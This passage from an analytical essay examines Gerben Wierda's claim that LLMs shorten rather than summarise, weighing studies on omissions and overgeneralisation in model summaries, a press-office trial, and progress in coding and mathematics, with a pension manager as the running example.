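OpenAI published a comparison alongside the paper, using a set of difficult factual questions:

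| Model (2025) | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model answered no more questions correctly than the older one, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers because it declined half the questions. It was still wrong on more than half of those it did answer. For the pension fund, a chatbot that refers members to a human adviser is much safer than one that invents retirement dates, but each referral takes an adviser's time, so someone has to decide how many are worthwhile.

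## What the talk led organisations to expect, and what happened

In his announcement, Wierda promises a view of the future but doesn't give it. The announcement also doesn't mention general AI (a system that can do most things a person can) or any danger to humanity. His forecast is in the YouTube video of the talk, and there is no known written version.

The announcement also does not include the argument that larger models alone would improve too slowly. Someone making that argument in 2023 could have cited the 2020 paper on GPT-3, in which Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Scores generally rose with size, but on some tests a tenfold increase raised them by only a few percentage points. A forecast based on those results would have assumed that developers would change only the size of their models, but much of the progress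 since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning.

Wierda's explanation implies that better models will make fewer mistakes but won't stop making them, because right and wrong answers come from the same process. Organisations will therefore have to keep checking the output. Summarising is a good test of this because everything the model needs should be in its context, whereas it may have no information about something like a stranger's birthday.

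### The missing council

Wierda himself had thought it reasonable to expect "ChatGPT and Friends" to summarise texts, but in a post on 27 May 2024 he explained why he had changed his mind. He had asked ChatGPT to summarise a 50-page Dutch paper on pensions, whose main proposal was a council of stakeholders. The proposal took up about a quarter of the main text, but ChatGPT left it out of the summary. Wierda also tried a second pensions paper and Google's Gemini, and concluded that the models shorten texts rather than summarise them.

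A pension fund might send a ten-page letter that explains the economic background at length and mentions in one sentence that contributions will double. Someone who only shortens the letter, trimming every paragraph by 90%, may well lose that sentence, while someone who summarises it will start there because they know what matters to the reader.

Shortening can't fully explain why the summary left out the council. If ChatGPT had cut the paper evenly, about a quarter of the summary would have been about the council. Wierda's idea that the parameters and the context both pull on the output explains the omission better. Many texts about pensions discuss ageing populations and contributions, and few propose a council of stakeholders, so the parameters may have pulled the summary towards the usual topics. If so, a model is most likely to leave out whatever is new in a document, which is often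 the reason somebody wrote it.

The omission may also have a more ordinary explanation. Chatbots sometimes give the model only parts of a long document, so the section on the council may never have reached it. Sampling also varies the result, so another attempt might have included the council. Wierda's trials are single cases, and he was the only judge. But he works at a pension manager and knew the subject well enough to notice the gap, while most readers would have seen a fluent, on-topic summary.

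*When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind* changed at least one reader's mind. He had largely given up on LLMs but still thought that summaries "might be an interesting use case". After reading Wierda's post, he wrote in *Worth Reading*, "I was wrong." The AI newsletter Ben's Bites picked up the post on 22 July 2024, the same day that Werdmuller linked to it. Two pensions papers are not much evidence for abandoning a use altogether, and larger studies have since had more mixed results.

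### Claims that grow in the summary

The largest of these studies, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), examined exaggeration. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals.

They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the numbers and spoke of a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective", turned a past result into a present-tense fact, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, "the drug helped 60% of the patients in the trial" is narrow, and "the drug helps patients" is broad. A summary overgeneralised if its conclusion was broad and the original's wasn't.

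Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions. The table shows how many of the summaries did, depending on the instructions:

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |

The newest of these models did worst, and all three did worse when told to avoid inaccuracies. An organisation can't assume that a newer model or a stricter prompt will solve the problem.

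A low temperature did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, perhaps because the most likely wording is often the source's own. People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change the temperature, but an organisation that builds its own summarising tool often can.

The Claude models' summaries of abstracts weren't significantly broader than the originals. Claude also produces its text one token at a time, so token prediction doesn't make the bias towards broader summaries unavoidable. Differences in training are a more likely cause. This counts against the view that nobody can fix such faults without first giving the models understanding.

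Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those experts had written of the same medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The researchers report that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, but this figure compares odds, not probabilities. If 30 in 100 expert summaries contained one, odds almost five times as high would mean that about 68 in 100 of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many.

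People also overgeneralise, and a broad conclusion isn't necessarily false. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the models' broad conclusions, yet Utrecht University's news item about their study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, says that the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure comes from the worst result of one model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, and measures breadth rather than inaccuracy.

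### A year in a press office

SciPak, the team that writes press summaries for the journal Science, tested ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for a year from December 2023. The team had it write three summaries of each of a set of papers that SciPak's writers had already covered themselves. The writers then scored the summaries from one to five on how compelling they were and whether SciPak could have used them. Eisenstadt (2025) concluded in *Can ChatGPT help science writers* that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards".

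Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the trial, gives an example in Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases anytime*. A study had found a correlation between a higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, but the correlation disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT suggested the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". An editor who hadn't read the paper could easily have missed the mistake, and reading the paper to find it uses up most of the time ChatGPT saves.

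Eisenstadt distinguishes between transcribing research and translating it for an audience, much as Wierda distinguishes between shortening and summarising. When her team asked for one summary of two studies, ChatGPT could only focus on one of them. It did well with review articles, she thinks because their human authors had already worked out what the research meant. As a rough guide for organisations, a chatbot will probably do better with a report that opens with its main findings than with one that leaves readers to work them out.

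The trial is weaker evidence than its length suggests. The writers knew which summaries came from ChatGPT, and they had a professional interest in the result because they were comparing those summaries with their own. Eisenstadt chose them because they knew the papers and could spot omissions, such as a failure to mention that a study was done in mice. She has no plans to repeat the trial with newer models.

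### Summaries in 2026

On average, people still write better summaries than newer models do. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The texts included Chinese fiction, news, recorded academic talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. Three raters judged each summary without knowing who or what had written it.

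The human summary ranked above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. The gaps in quality were modest, with human summaries scoring 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for how informative and faithful they were. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored slightly higher than people for coherence, so a reader who judges a summary by how well it reads may prefer a less informative one.

Liu and colleagues also found a pattern that partly fits Wierda's description. The models kept closer to the order of the source, as one would expect from a shortened text, while people reorganised the material. But the models also shortened less than people did. On this evidence, "it only shortens" overstates how much the models shorten and underrates the content of their summaries, which raters found only somewhat less informative than people's.

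The researchers worried that the models might have seen some of the human summaries in training, so they had people write new ones, and the human lead over the models grew. People also stayed ahead when the researchers asked the models to correct their own work. They didn't test models trained specifically to summarise, which could do better.

Invented facts now seem to be a smaller problem than omitted ones, at least when the strongest models work from a document. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models with questions about scientific papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers with no hallucinations or distortions, while seven answers from the much smaller GPT-5 Nano contained such errors. But all the models left out relevant information, and the larger ones did so more often than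 the smaller ones.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A checker can compare each sentence of a summary with the source and find nothing wrong, even if the main proposal is missing. An organisation also cannot safely leave this check to another LLM. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared LLM and human ratings of how well summaries covered the content of government reports averaging 27,000 words. On a scale where 1 means the two sets of ratings put the summaries in the same order and 0 means no relationship, the best LLM method reached 0.02, while BLANC, an older automatic measure, reached 0.58.

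The hypothetical architect at the pension manager might therefore let staff use a chatbot to decide which reports to read, but not to brief the board on a report nobody has read. The best documents for testing a new model have an unusual main proposal, because a model can write a plausible summary of a conventional document without using much of the text.

### Better code and mathematics

Models have improved much more at programming than at summarising. Conffab's *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026) reproduces Willison's view that in 2023 it was "entirely correct" to say that LLMs write garbage code, and that this remained true for most of 2024. He attributes the change in 2025 to reasoning models that developers trained on code with reinforcement learning. In February 2026 Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that coding agents (models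 that write, run and correct programs over many steps) "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

Models have also become much better at mathematics. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, which is enough for a gold medal. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, also solved five. It worked in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof.

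The problems were new, so the systems can't have copied the solutions from their training text. Anyone who concluded from Wierda's phrase "autocomplete on steroids" that such systems would only rearrange existing text was wrong. His account of how errors arise holds up better. A model can produce many failed proofs before a correct one, and a proof checker rejects the failures. Software tests give programmers a similar but less complete safeguard. No comparable program can verify that a summary of a pensions paper includes what matters to the board, which may be one reason summarising has improved more slowly.

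Most office work is more like the summary than the proof. For example, no program can confirm that a letter to a pension fund member answers the question the member meant to ask, so someone at the fund still has to check it.

### Wierda's later views

Wierda has responded to some of this progress in later posts. In one, according to its short description on R&A, he says that reasoning models don't reason. He calls their written steps another "level of indirection" in the approximation, "sometimes powerful" and "always costly". He keeps his view of the mechanism but concedes that the results can be good. For a buyer, the power and the cost matter more than whether "reasoning" is the right word.

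In another post he proposes calling the systems "Wide AI" instead of artificial general intelligence. He was responding to the strong results of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, and to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that the company could build general AI. Wierda suspects that such claims come from confusion about what "learning" means. "Wide" reasonably describes models that can summarise European laws in 24 languages and write working programs. The Olympiad results count against the term if it also implies that the models are shallow everywhere.

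In talks in 2024, he made his broadest forecast, that IT as a whole would reach a "Complexity Crunch" rather than a singularity, the supposed point at which machines begin to improve themselves beyond human control. He argues that IT gives organisations reliable performance but makes them harder to change, because each new system depends on others that people are afraid to touch. Coding agents could ease the problem by helping programmers understand and rewrite old systems, or worsen it by making it easier to add new ones. At a pension manager, the time needed to implement a change in the retirement rules would be a better measure of this effect than the amount of code its programmers produce.
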